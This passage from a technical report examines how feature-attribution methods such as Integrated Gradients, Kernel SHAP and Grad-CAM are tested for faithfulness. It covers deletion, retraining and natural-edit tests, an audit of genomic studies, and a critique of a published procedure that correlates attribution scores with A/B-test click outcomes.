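| With random features | 9.0% | 56.3 s | 82.7% |
| With irrelevant features | 9.7% | 62.2 s | 81.2% |

No explanation method significantly changed the revenue lost, the accuracy or the escalation rate compared with the risk score alone. TreeSHAP slowed the analysts by about 16 seconds and TreeInterpreter by about 14. Yet the analysts felt more confident with real explanations, and the share of decisions they marked "I'm sure" was more than 10 percentage points higher.

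An earlier study with the same analysts concluded that explanations improved accuracy. In that study, half the purchases were fraudulent, compared with 15% in the new one, and every mistake counted equally regardless of the purchase's value.

The new study has its own weaknesses. The analysts worked through the conditions in a fixed order, in which TreeSHAP was the first explanation and the two controls came last, so practice may explain some of the differences in speed. The test was also not very sensitive, since even LIME's extra loss of 2.7 points was not statistically significant. And the result doesn't show whether the scores were wrong about the model or right about it but useless for spotting fraud.

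### Deletion and insertion

A more direct way to check faithfulness is to change the input and run the model again. A deletion test masks the features one at a time, from the highest score to the lowest, and records the prediction at each step. If the ranking is good, the prediction falls quickly and the area under its curve is small. An insertion test starts from a fully masked input and restores the features in the same order, so a good ranking gives a large area.

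On the two-phrase banner, deleting "Free trial" first lowers the prediction from 6 to 1, while deleting "Unlimited songs" first lowers it from 6 to 2. Deleting the remaining phrase then lowers it to 0 in both cases. Methods that rank "Free trial" higher therefore score better on the test. Integrated Gradients and ablation both do this, so they tie, although Integrated Gradients gives the phrase 3.5 and ablation gives it 5. Someone choosing between two edits may need the sizes as well as the order.

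Redundant phrases mislead this test just as they mislead ablation: whichever one it removes first appears useless, as Zhou, Booth and colleagues point out.

The best-known fault is that a masked input looks unlike anything in the training data. Covering parts of a photograph with grey squares may lower the prediction because the squares hide something important or because the model handles strange pictures badly, and the test doesn't show which.

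Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how strange such inputs are to a language model. They counted a text as out of distribution if the model gave it a lower likelihood than 99% of the original sentences. In film reviews, they altered the words that Kernel SHAP scored highest. For a general-purpose model, deleting the words left 81.4% of the texts out of distribution, and replacing them with a marker for an unknown word left 99.8% out of distribution. For a version fine-tuned on film reviews, the figures were 0.6% and 1.3%. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh cite evidence that fine-tuning makes a model less sensitive to such changes of style, so the lower figures don't mean the altered sentences were natural.

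A better mask is hard to find because, as *Back to the Baseline* (2025) reports, the masks that remove information most efficiently also push images out of distribution fastest. Insertion begins with an unnatural image, so it favours maps that make the image look familiar to the model in the fewest steps. *ICE* (2026) recommends repeating the test with several kinds of replacement, since each creates its own artefacts. If a method does well with only one kind, that replacement is probably responsible for the result.

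### Remove and retrain

In 2019 Hooker and colleagues proposed remove-and-retrain, or ROAR. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring features from every example, trains a new model on the altered data and measures its accuracy. Because the new model has learned from altered inputs, their unfamiliarity no longer explains a drop in accuracy. If the scores identified the features that matter, the new model should perform badly. For many popular attribution methods, removing the highest-scoring features reduced accuracy no more than removing features at random.

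*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of this result to the "sign issue". ROAR removes features with high positive scores but leaves those with large negative scores, which can be just as informative.

Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of dog and cat photographs, and a ball appears in 60% of the dog photographs and 20% of the cat photographs. The ball supports the label "dog", so it gets a positive score in dog photographs and a negative score in cat photographs. ROAR then deletes the ball from the dog photographs only. Before the deletion, three quarters of the photographs with a ball showed a dog. Afterwards, every photograph with a ball shows a cat, and the retrained network can use the ball to recognise a fifth of the cats. The network's accuracy stays high even though the scores were right.

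Ranking features by the absolute size of their scores would avoid this. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-scoring features, remove the rest and retrain, so that higher accuracy means better scores. They also offer a version that retrains only the network's final classification layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it runs about 100 times faster than full retraining. They pair it with a test that removes the features with the largest scores of either sign, and use the area between the two accuracy curves as the result.

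On three small image datasets, Integrated Gradients scored 72.5, 20.0 and 21.7 by this measure, while plain gradients scored 26.0, −1.4 and −0.4. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients scored 21.5 with the ResNet50 network but only 3.3 with SwinT. Adding noise to the points along its path raised the scores to about 30 for both networks.

Cai and colleagues suggest that interactions in SwinT may have cancelled out along the straight path that Integrated Gradients follows from the baseline to the input. For $f = (x_1 - x_2)^2$, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives both features zero. But setting either feature to zero raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so an editor would be wrong to ignore them.

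The argument for the new tests is partly circular. Cai and colleagues expect Integrated Gradients to do best on theoretical grounds, and count the small-scale rankings in its favour as a sign that the tests work, so those rankings can't also be independent evidence for the method. Retraining also changes the model under study. Zhou, Booth and colleagues note that a new model may reach the same accuracy using a different feature, which makes a correct score look wrong. Keeping the hidden layers fixed reduces this problem, since the network can't relearn its features from scratch.

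### Natural edits

Replacing words with other ordinary words also avoids strange inputs. This resembles an edit pair, but the check uses the predicted change instead of a measured outcome.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh trained a second language model as an editor. It rewrites the highest-scoring 10% of a text's words to try to change the first model's label, for example from "positive" to "negative". If the label stays the same, the editor rewrites 20%, and so on up to 50%. The fewer words it must rewrite to change the label, the better the scores. For the general-purpose model and words chosen by Kernel SHAP, between 1.7% and 6.4% of the rewritten reviews were out of distribution, depending on the editor.

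With the fine-tuned model and one of the editors, changing the label of a film review meant changing 44.6% of its words on average when the words were chosen at random. The figure was 44.1% with Kernel SHAP and 45.7% with Integrated Gradients, so neither helped much. Feature ablation, which erases each word in turn, needed only 35.5%. But the Integrated Gradients scores came from five steps along the path, far fewer than its inventors recommend, so this may be a poor test of the method. With the general-purpose model on news articles, no method consistently beat random choice.

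Natural edits still need a control, because models can respond to any change of wording. *Compared to What?* (2026) recommends measuring the response to harmless edits as well. If changing "Free trial" to "Trial for free" moves a predicted click rate as much as replacing it with "Credit card required", the effect of the second edit is weak evidence that the model is responding to the meaning of the words.

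In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) compared Integrated Gradients with ablation effects inside two language models. Each prompt described an ethical dilemma and asked whether its author was in the wrong. They made a second version of each prompt by adding or removing a sentence suggesting that the author was. They then trained a small add-on network to adjust a model's internal activations at each token (a word or piece of a word) so that the model's next-word predictions for one version resembled those for the other. They used Integrated Gradients to estimate how much each adjustment contributed to the improved match.

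To check the scores, Im and colleagues switched off one adjustment at a time and measured how much worse the match became. For each response, they did this for the five adjustments with the largest scores and five random ones. They calculated the rank correlation between scores and effects, which compares only the order of the two lists. The median correlation was 0.58 for Gemma-4-E4B-it and 0.68 for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Ranking the adjustments by size alone gave 0.36 and 0.53, so the scores matched the order of the effects better than size did, though by a smaller margin in the second model.

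Choosing half the adjustments for their extreme scores probably raised these correlations. But even perfectly computed scores needn't give a correlation of 1, because Integrated Gradients and ablation assign credit for joint effects differently. The scores are also for internal adjustments, not words in the prompt, and come from one kind of edit on one dataset, so there is little reason to expect the same correlations for the words of a headline.

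### The audit of genomic models

Genomics is an example of a field that relies on whether explanations seem plausible. In *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) found 3,575 studies from 2010 to 2025 that applied explanation methods to biological data. A language model extracted the details from each paper, and one of the three researchers checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with 98% of the results.

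Of these studies, 86% used a single explanation method. Nearly half judged the explanations by visual inspection, for instance by checking whether the highlighted regions matched known biology. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, ran laboratory experiments to test the explanations. Most papers showed one to three successes and typically didn't disclose whether other cases had failed.

Zhou, Huang and Li then ran their own test on transcription factors, proteins that bind to short, characteristic DNA sequences and help control genes. They trained three models to predict whether a stretch of DNA binds a given factor, and applied five attribution methods to each model: Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LIME, in-silico mutagenesis (which changes each DNA letter and reruns the model) and the Categorical Jacobian. More than 88,000 sequences had a known binding site.

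The methods often disagreed. The highest average rank correlation between any two was 0.373, for in-silico mutagenesis and LIME, and the average for Integrated Gradients and the Categorical Jacobian was −0.021. These figures cover every position in the sequence, including many that may hardly affect the model's output and whose order could be mostly noise.

The 20 highest-scoring positions are more informative. The two methods that agreed most, DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients, had an average Jaccard similarity (shared positions divided by all positions on either list) of 0.494. This means they agreed on roughly two thirds of the positions, since two lists of 20 that share 13 positions have a similarity of 13/27, or 0.48. Zhou, Huang and Li instead interpret 0.494 as agreement on fewer than half of the important positions.

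The deletion test masked the highest-scoring DNA letters first. On the model with the fullest reported results, Integrated Gradients did best for most factors. But methods that did well on deletion did not always find the known binding site. A second test took the stretch of DNA with the highest total score, set to the same length as the site, and measured how much of the site it covered. For CTCF, a factor with a long and distinctive site, the median overlap was above 0.5 for every method. Medians fell to between 0.2 and 0.4 for MAX, which was also chosen as an easy case, and for GATA1, which has a short and variable site, except that the Categorical Jacobian's median on GATA1 was close to zero.

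Two other factors, SP1 and TBP, bind in regions with unusual proportions of the four DNA letters. For these, nearly all overlaps were close to zero, and the deletion test also went badly, because masking the top positions hardly lowered the predictions. The models may have learned to recognise the proportions of letters instead of the site, in which case the error doesn't come from the attribution method. Either way, a researcher could have produced convincing pictures by publishing only the few sequences where the highlights covered the site.

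Zhou, Huang and Li recommend adding laboratory experiments to the other checks rather than replacing them, because experiments are expensive. They suggest running computational tests first, then experiments on a random sample from the whole range of scores, with the targets registered in advance and all the results published. Researchers who test only their most confident explanations never learn how often the others fail, and a shop that tests only its highest-scoring suggestions has the same problem. High-throughput assays, which measure many mutations at once, make random samples easier to obtain.

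### What a measured outcome adds

The model's response is the right test for an engineer who wants to know what the model relies on. In the X-ray example, erasing the watermark changes the prediction a lot but does nothing to the patient. A method that gives the watermark a high score is therefore correct about the model, but checking it against outcomes would count it as a failure.

No single test of the model's response settles whether a method is faithful, though. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that tests rest on different assumptions and that their conclusions can vary between tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest giving up the search for a perfectly faithful method and asking instead whether a method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

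Human judgement matters when testing whether people can use the scores. Researchers can test this as the fraud study did, by giving people their real task, measuring the results that matter to the business, and including irrelevant explanations as a control. If the study had instead asked the analysts how confident they felt, the explanations would have appeared to work.

A marketer needs to know whether an edit suggested by the scores will bring more clicks, and rerunning the model can't show that. If a model wrongly favours question marks, as the small headline model did, a high score for a question mark will pass a test that reruns the model, and only readers' clicks will reveal the mistake. An A/B test also avoids masked inputs, since both versions are real, readable pages.

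However, agreement with clicks can't replace a test of faithfulness. An experienced copywriter could score the phrases on a page without seeing the model, and those scores might predict A/B test results very well. But they wouldn't show how the model works, because replacing its weights with random numbers wouldn't change them.

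## How is agreement between scores and measured outcomes calculated?

Kong and colleagues published a three-step procedure for comparing score changes with outcome changes, and gave pseudo-code for text and for images. Both versions in a pair must come from the same experiment.

### The three steps

The old version $X$ has a measured success rate $Y$, and the new version $X'$ has rate $Y'$. The procedure treats each version as a bag of features, and feature $x$ in version $X$ has the score $c_X(x)$.

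1. Find the features that appear in only one of the two versions: $S = (X \setminus X') \cup (X' \setminus X)$.
2. Add up the scores of those features in each version, and subtract the old total from the new one. Do the same with the success rates:

$$\Delta c = \sum_{x \in X' \cap S} c_{X'}(x) \;-\; \sum_{x \in X \cap S} c_X(x), \qquad \Delta Y = Y' - Y.$$

3. Repeat this for every pair, and calculate the Pearson correlation between the two lists:

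$$\rho = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(\Delta c, \Delta Y)}{\sigma_{\Delta c}\,\sigma_{\Delta Y}}.$$

Adding up scores treats the total as a forecast of the features' combined effect. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) does this to evaluate scores for the sources behind a language model's answer. It uses the sum to forecast how much less probable the answer becomes when those sources are removed together, then compares the forecast with the actual change in the model's probability. Kong and colleagues instead compare their forecast with what visitors did.

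### Comparing two texts

For text, the features are words. The code turns each text into a set of words and finds the words that are in only one set. It then builds a mask for each text, with a 1 at the position of each of those words and a 0 everywhere else. To get a text's total, it multiplies the mask by the scores, position by position, and adds up the products.

Suppose a shop changes "Join Prime today" to "Try Prime free today". "Prime" and "today" are in both versions, so the masks are (1, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). If "Join" scores 0.4 percentage points in the old version, and "Try" and "free" score 0.5 and 0.9 percentage points in the new one, the score change is (0.5 + 0.9) − 0.4 = +1.0 percentage points. If the click rate rose from 2.0% to 2.6%, the outcome change is +0.6 percentage points. This edit pair contributes the point (1.0, 0.6) to the correlation.

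The calculation ignores any leakage into the scores of "Prime" and "today", and some ordinary edits produce a lot of leakage. Changing "free" to "not free" puts only "not" in the mask, although the model's response to "free" has presumably changed too. Word sets also ignore order and repetition. If an editor moves "free" from the end of a sentence to the beginning, both versions contain the same words, so both masks are all zeros and the calculated score change is zero, however much the scores or clicks actually changed.

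### Comparing two images

Two screenshots have no shared vocabulary, so the code matches their regions using a vision network's feature maps, which are coarse grids of the kind Grad-CAM uses.

1. Run both images through the network and keep the list of numbers for each grid cell.
2. Compare every cell of one image with every cell of the other by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists are proportional and falls as they diverge.
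3. For each cell, keep the similarity of its best match anywhere in the other image.
4. Apply a threshold, so that cells without a good match count as edited. This gives a mask for each image.
5. Resize the masks to fit the attribution maps, add up the scores inside each mask, and subtract.

For example, suppose a designer replaces a payment icon in a banner with a smiling face. The cell over the icon has a highest similarity of 0.45 to any cell in the new banner. The highest similarity is 0.85 for the cells beside it, because a cell's numbers also reflect its surroundings, and 0.97 for the plain background. With a threshold of 0.8, only the icon counts as edited, while a threshold of 0.9 also includes its neighbours. The pseudo-code doesn't specify the threshold, so two teams could get different score changes from the same images and attribution maps.

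A cell can match any position in the other image, so a button moved from the bottom of the page to the top doesn't count as edited. Like the word sets, the image version detects additions and removals but mostly misses rearrangements.

### Why should a higher-scoring replacement help?

Kong and colleagues support the procedure with a proposition that if a marketer replaces a feature $\bar{x}$ with a feature $\bar{x}'$ that has an equal or higher score, the success rate will not fall. The proposition requires that the real success rate be the sum of the features' true contributions, and that the model give the new version a higher prediction exactly when that version's success rate is higher.

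The proof is short. The scores on a page sum to the prediction $C(X)$, so after the replacement

$$C(X') = C(X) + c(\bar{x}') - c(\bar{x}) \ge C(X).$$

Since the model ranks versions correctly, $Y' \ge Y$.

The equation holds only without leakage, meaning that the scores of the unedited features stay fixed. The stated conditions don't guarantee this, which is easy to miss because the notation $c(x)$ suggests that a phrase has the same score on every page. Chemists have the same problem. In *MolLedger*, Ji (2026) compared scores for pairs of similar molecules and, for every property except logD (a measure of how strongly a compound prefers fat to water), found it hard to keep the scores of the shared atoms constant.

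The ranking condition is also hard to meet. Kong and colleagues paraphrase it as a positive correlation between predictions and success rates, but their proof uses a stronger condition. A model can separate good pages from bad ones across a whole site and still rank two versions of the same page in the wrong order, because the versions usually differ much less. Kong and colleagues do measure how often the model orders pairs correctly, which they call pairwise accuracy. If it is below 100%, the proposition fails for some edits, even without leakage.

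The proof relies only on predictions and the ranking condition, not on the assumption that true contributions add up. That assumption matters for a stronger claim in the conference slides, where Kong and colleagues infer from matching totals that the scores themselves approach the true contributions. This could hold if every phrase contributed a fixed amount wherever it appeared and past pages had mixed the phrases thoroughly. But if "free" and "trial" always appear together and bring 6 clicks between them, scores of 3 and 3 fit the data as well as 5 and 1, and an editor who wants to drop one of the words needs to know which is right.

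The scores the procedure tests also differ from the scores a marketer sees beforehand. The system recommends phrases by their average score over past content, but the test uses the new phrase's score on the finished new page, which doesn't exist when the marketer is choosing. A good test result therefore supports the list of recommended phrases only indirectly.

### The sign-alignment fault

The proposition concerns direction: a higher score should mean more clicks. The published pseudo-code calculates a statistic that can lose the direction altogether.

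The paper's formula for $\rho$ and the slides both describe an ordinary correlation between score changes and outcome changes. The code instead correlates two substitutes,

$$d_C = \operatorname{sign}(Y' - Y)\,\Delta c, \qquad d_Y = |Y' - Y|.$$

The code reverses the sign of both changes whenever the new version did worse, so every pair runs from the worse version to the better one. Kong and colleagues say they lack direct access to $\Delta c$ and $\Delta Y$, which is puzzling because both appear in the formulas for the substitutes.

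Alignment has the advantage that the result no longer depends on which version counts as the old one. After alignment, score changes in the right direction are positive and those in the wrong direction are negative, so their average is a good indication of whether the scores can be trusted. But the Pearson correlation first subtracts each list's average, which removes that information.

Three invented edit pairs show the damage.

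| Edit pair | Outcome change | Score change | Aligned outcome change | Aligned score change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| B | −2 | +2 | 2 | −2 |
| C | +3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |

The scores predict the wrong direction in all three tests, so a marketer who followed them would choose the worse version each time. Yet the aligned changes lie exactly on a rising line, so the published statistic is +1, the highest possible value. The ordinary correlation of the unaligned changes is about −0.68, since the products of the deviations sum to −8.67 and the squared deviations sum to 12.67 in each list.

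The statistic can also fail when the scores are right every time. If the outcome changes stay the same and the score changes are +1, −1 and +1, all the aligned score changes equal 1. The formula divides by their standard deviation, which is zero, so the statistic is undefined. The ordinary correlation for these changes is 0.92.

Score changes that equal the outcome changes also give +1, so a high value of the statistic can't distinguish perfect scores from those in the table. It shows only that larger effects go with larger aligned score changes, which can be true even when those changes are all negative, since −1 is larger than −3. The code also has trouble with ties. If the two versions have the same success rate, the sign is zero under the usual convention, so the pair enters as (0, 0) even if the scores predict a large effect.

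The precedent Kong and colleagues cite for correlating absolute differences has a different purpose. *Absolute Neighbour Difference based Correlation Test for Detecting Heteroscedastic Relationships* (Zhang, 2021) tests whether the spread of one variable changes with another. The test sorts the data by the second variable, takes the absolute difference in the first between neighbouring points, and checks whether large differences cluster together. It deliberately ignores whether the average rises or falls, which makes sense for a question about spread. A marketer, however, needs to know whether an edit will raise or lower the click rate.

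### Correlation through the origin

Evolutionary biologists solved a closely related problem decades ago. To see whether two traits evolve together, such as body mass and the size of an animal's home range, they compare differences between related species. Nobody can say which species should be subtracted from which, so the signs are arbitrary. Garland, Harvey and Ives (1992), in *Procedures for the Analysis of Comparative Data Using Phylogenetically Independent Contrasts*, recommend the same flip for graphs: make every difference on the horizontal axis positive and switch the sign of the other where necessary. But they insist that any correlation or regression must then go through the origin, which means leaving out the step that subtracts the averages:

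$$r_0 = \frac{\sum \Delta c\,\Delta Y}{\sqrt{\sum (\Delta c)^2 \,\sum (\Delta Y)^2}}.$$

Reversing both signs in a pair doesn't change its product or its squares, so $r_0$ is the same with or without alignment. It is −10/14, or −0.71, for the three pairs in the table and +0.93 for the scores that were always right. Changing only the last step of the code would therefore fix the calculation.

The repaired statistic, $r_0$, can overstate how well scores agree with outcomes when most edits succeed. If the outcome changes are 1, 2 and 3 and the score changes are 3, 2 and 1, $r_0$ is +0.71 because each score change has the same sign as its outcome change. The ordinary correlation is −1 because the scores rank the three improvements in reverse order. Both figures are worth reporting when nearly all the outcome changes have the same sign.

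The Amazon data may be such a case. To save computing time, Kong and colleagues compared each control only with its best-performing treatment. The code flips nothing when that treatment beat the control, so the published statistic equals the ordinary correlation if the best treatment won every test. They don't report how often it lost, so the fault could have changed their results a lot or not at all. Comparing only the best treatments also removes most of the edits that did harm, and a marketer would want to know whether the scores can be used to predict those.

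### When neither version came first

An ordinary correlation needs a rule for which version to subtract from the other. A shop testing a change to an existing page can base the rule on which version came first, but two headlines written for the same article have no such order.

Computational chemists face this problem when they calculate how much more strongly one molecule binds to a protein than another. *Best practices for constructing, preparing, and evaluating protein-ligand binding affinity benchmarks* (Hahn, Bayly and colleagues, 2021) points out that $N$ differences can be written in $2^N/2$ distinct ways (512 for ten differences), and that each can give a different correlation. The three pairs in the table above can be written in four ways, which give correlations of +1, −0.68, −0.91 and −0.91. The way used in the pseudo-code gives +1.

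Hahn and colleagues advise against correlations for such differences and prefer measures of error, as does *Best Practices for Alchemical Free Energy Calculations* (2020), because reversing a pair doesn't change the size of its error. Both guides also allow a fixed sign convention, such as making all the values positive. This makes the correlation reproducible, but it can still be badly wrong, as with the value of +1. Hahn and colleagues also suggest entering every pair in both directions, which is safer because both sets of differences then average zero and the ordinary correlation equals the correlation through the origin.

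### Choosing a statistic

The four edit pairs from the beginning of this report had score changes of 0.6, 0.2, −0.1 and −0.3 and outcome changes of 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and −0.1. The table shows six statistics for these pairs, calculated with the original score changes, with every score change multiplied by ten, and with 0.5 added to every original score change.

| Statistic | Question it answers | Original | Ten times larger | 0.5 added |
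|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | Do the changes follow a rising straight line? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Correlation through the origin | Do they follow a rising line through zero? | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Rank correlation | Do the scores put the edits in the right order? | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Share of correct signs | Do the scores tell improvements from harm? | 100% | 100% | 50% |
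| Mean absolute error | How far off is a typical score change? | 0.15 | 2.75 | 0.50 |
| Regression slope | How much outcome change goes with one unit of score change? | 0.67 | 0.07 | 0.67 |

Adding 0.5 makes all four edits score as improvements, including the two that did harm, but it doesn't change the Pearson or rank correlation. A high value of either correlation therefore doesn't assure an editor that a positive score change means more clicks.

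The Pearson correlation is also sensitive to a single extreme edit. Four pairs at (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a correlation of zero, but adding a fifth at (10, 10) raises it to 0.95. Rank correlation replaces the values with their positions in order, so it rises only to 0.56. Rank correlation suits a shop that has fifty ideas and enough traffic to test ten, since the shop needs the best ideas near the top of the list and can measure the size of each effect in the experiment. Hahn and colleagues make a similar point about chemists deciding which molecules to buy or synthesise.

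A shop deciding whether to go ahead with one proposed edit cares more about whether it will raise or lower the outcome. *Structure-Aware Compound–Protein Affinity Prediction via Graph Neural Networks with Group Lasso Regularization* compares attribution methods on pairs of compounds by their share of correct signs, called "global direction". A pair counts as correct if the difference in scores over the atoms the compounds don't share has the same sign as the measured difference in activity. The benchmark depends on the pairs and isn't always 50%. If 80% of the edits in a dataset were improvements, a method that called every edit an improvement would get 80%. The statistic also gives a gain of 0.01 points the same weight as a gain of 2 points, although chance could easily reverse the smaller one.

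Mean absolute error, which Ji uses for molecules, is the average distance between score change and outcome change. It suits a shop that must weigh the extra clicks against the cost of a redesign. The error needs to be compared with a benchmark, such as forecasting no change for all four pairs, which gives an error of 0.25. The original scores do better than this, with an error of 0.15, and both altered sets do worse. Taking the square root of the average squared error instead gives more weight to a few large misses.

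The slope in the table comes from a regression of outcome changes on score changes. A slope of 0.67 means that each extra point of score change went with about two thirds of a point in clicks, so differences between edits were larger in the scores than in the clicks. If the slope is similar on new pairs, the shop can correct for this by multiplying score changes by the slope. A slope above 1 may result from leakage alone. When an editor deleted "Free trial" from the two-phrase banner, the score fell by 3.5 while the prediction fell by 5. Even if visitors had behaved exactly as the model predicted, the outcome change would have been 1.4 times the score change. The slope doesn't measure how widely the points scatter around the line, so it needs to be reported with a correlation or an error.

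Slopes and errors make sense only if the scores are in the same units as the outcome. Kong and colleagues' network ends with a sigmoid, a function that converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and their description doesn't make clear whether the scores sum to the click rate or to the sigmoid's input. Raising that input by 0.1 adds about 0.1 percentage points to a click rate of 1%, but about 0.9 points to a click rate of 10%. If the scores sum to the input, equal score changes should produce unequal outcome changes on different pages, and even the Pearson correlation will understate the scores' accuracy. Converting the measured click rates to the input's scale before subtracting them would remove the mismatch.

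## What have tests on web pages and adverts found?

Kong and colleagues tested attribution methods on Amazon's own marketing experiments and found that some agreed with measured clicks several times better than others. They published only ratios between the methods, so their paper doesn't show how closely the best method matched the clicks. Their edit pairs came from past experiments, in which the scores had played no part in choosing the edits. In other advertising trials, researchers made new edits and measured the clicks, but only one trial used a map of important regions to decide what to change.

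### The Amazon data and model

Kong and colleagues split tens of thousands of pieces of content into 50% for training, 10% for validation and 40% for testing. Some of the test content came from locations on the site that were not in the training data.

Four networks each turn one kind of input into a list of numbers. ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, processes a screenshot of the content, and BERT, a language model from 2018, processes the text. Two simpler networks process the location and the categories. A fifth network combines the four lists into a predicted success rate. The team first trained each of the four networks to predict the success rate on its own, then trained the whole system together. They kept the image network frozen in this second stage because full-size screenshots needed too much memory.

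Compared with an earlier linear model that used hand-made features, the full system reduced the root-mean-square error by 68% on familiar locations and by 66% on new ones. Much of that improvement does not help in judging an edit. A network that received only the location reduced the error by 54% on familiar locations, presumably because some spots on the site attract far more clicks than others. But location cannot help predict which of two versions of a page will do better if both appear in the same spot.

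Pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs that a model orders correctly, is closer to what an editor needs. On new locations, the new system's pairwise accuracy was 38% higher than the linear model's, again in relative terms. If the linear model got half the pairs right, as guessing would, the new system got 69% right. The linear model's accuracy was at most 72%, because the new system's cannot exceed 100%.

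The image network alone predicted clicks poorly. On familiar locations, its mean absolute error was 19% larger than the linear model's, while the text network's was 64% smaller. Kong and colleagues applied the attribution methods to these two networks separately when producing recommendations. If they also did so in the test, weak agreement between the image scores and outcomes could be due to the network's poor predictions rather than the attribution method.

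### Agreement relative to Grad-CAM

The published results give each method's correlation between score changes and outcome changes as a percentage increase or decrease from Grad-CAM's.

| Method | Text | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0% | 0% |
| Integrated Gradients | +288% | +55% |
| Kernel SHAP | +109% | −18% |
| Feature ablation | −14% | +0.5% |
| PCA combination of all four | +493% | +145% |

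A figure of +288% means the correlation was 3.88 times Grad-CAM's. The PCA combination came first and Integrated Gradients second for both text and images. The other three ranked differently for text and images. Kernel SHAP was third on text but last on images, and ablation was last on text but almost level with Grad-CAM on images.

Kong and colleagues describe the +493% as a very high correlation and conclude that marketers should consider changing their templates according to the scores. But the figure is an increase over Grad-CAM's correlation, which could have been close to zero. If Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.01, the PCA combination's was about 0.06, which would be useless to a marketer.

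Such percentages are also unstable when the reference correlation is small. If Grad-CAM's correlation were 0.05 and the combination's were 0.30, the increase would be 500%. If another sample of edit pairs changed only Grad-CAM's correlation, the increase would be 275% at 0.08 and 1,400% at 0.02. Kong and colleagues report neither a confidence interval nor the number of edit pairs, so readers cannot tell how much of the ranking is due to chance.

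Text scores may not have agreed better with clicks than image scores did, even though the percentages for text were larger. If Grad-CAM's correlation was 0.05 on text and 0.20 on images, the combination reached 0.30 on text and 0.49 on images.

### How high could the correlations be?

The percentages do set some limits, because no correlation can exceed 1. Let $\rho_G$ be Grad-CAM's correlation, and let $p_m$ be the published increase for method $m$, written as a fraction (so 2.88 for +288%). If $\rho_G$ is positive, then

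$$\rho_m = (1+p_m)\,\rho_G \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_G \le \frac{1}{1+p_{\text{PCA}}}.$$

This gives $\rho_G \le 1/5.93$, or about 0.17, on text and $\rho_G \le 1/2.45$, or about 0.41, on images. Multiplying these limits by each of the other methods' ratios gives the limits for those methods. The table also shows what the correlations would be if the PCA combination had reached 0.30.

| Method | Text: upper limit | Text: if PCA is 0.30 | Images: upper limit | Images: if PCA is 0.30 |
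|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Feature ablation | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| PCA combination | 1.00 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

The upper limits are very generous, since they would be reached only if the combination predicted every outcome change perfectly. Even so, they are low for some methods. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation in outcome changes that a straight line through the score changes can account for. On text, that share is at most 3% for Grad-CAM, 2% for ablation and 12% for Kernel SHAP. For Integrated Gradients, it could be anywhere from close to zero to 43%.

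These limits also apply to the sign-aligned statistic in the published pseudo-code, which is a Pearson correlation too.

The percentages would mean something different if Grad-CAM's correlation was negative. For example, if it was −0.10 on text and the percentages are relative to its absolute size, then Integrated Gradients reached +0.19, Kernel SHAP about +0.01, ablation −0.11 and the combination +0.39. Kong and colleagues give no hint that this happened, but they could have ruled it out by publishing one actual correlation.

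### Why did Integrated Gradients and the combination do best?

Kong and colleagues suggest that Integrated Gradients is more accurate on images because it works on the original image, while Grad-CAM works on the network's intermediate activations. This is plausible, since Grad-CAM's coarse grid blurs an edited icon into its surroundings. But working on the original image can't be enough, because Kernel SHAP and feature ablation also do this and were no better than Grad-CAM on images.

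Kernel SHAP may have done poorly on images because it samples feature subsets at random, and a screenshot with millions of pixels has far more subsets than a line of text. With a limited number of model runs, its image scores may be much noisier. On text, a large gain over Grad-CAM, the reference method, is weak evidence that a method works well, because Grad-CAM was designed for convolutional networks and BERT isn't one.

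For the PCA combination, the proposed explanation is the variance that the four methods share. But there is a limit to how far combining methods can improve on each of them. Suppose the combination adds up the four sets of scores with fixed positive weights, and that the four sets of score changes are positively correlated with one another or uncorrelated. Its correlation with the outcome changes can then be no higher than

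$$\sqrt{\rho_1^2+\rho_2^2+\rho_3^2+\rho_4^2},$$

where the four terms are the squared correlations of the separate methods. The limit is reached only if the methods are uncorrelated. Any overlap between them lowers it, because averaging methods that make the same errors cancels less.

For text, the published ratios are 1, 3.88, 2.09 and 0.86, so the limit is 4.60 times Grad-CAM's correlation, or +360%, but the reported figure is +493%. For images, the limit is +126% and the reported figure is +145%. The published results therefore can't come from averaging methods that broadly agree, again assuming that Grad-CAM's correlation is positive.

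At least one of the assumptions must be wrong. Some methods' scores may have moved in opposite directions, which would not fit the shared-variance explanation. Or the weights may have varied between pages, because the analysis ran separately on each page or because the later rescaling multiplied each page's scores by a different number. Until someone knows which happened, the combination's first place is hard to interpret, and another shop that averages the four methods shouldn't expect the same gain.

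### Which edit pairs went into the test?

Kong and colleagues left many edits out of the test. They kept only the best treatment for each control, which can inflate the outcome changes, and dropped images with more than 5 million pixels because computing attributions for them took too long. Amazon's screenshots range from 1,000 by 1,000 to 6,000 by 6,000 pixels, so this limit excluded even a screenshot of 2,500 by 2,500. The image results may not hold for long, crowded pages.

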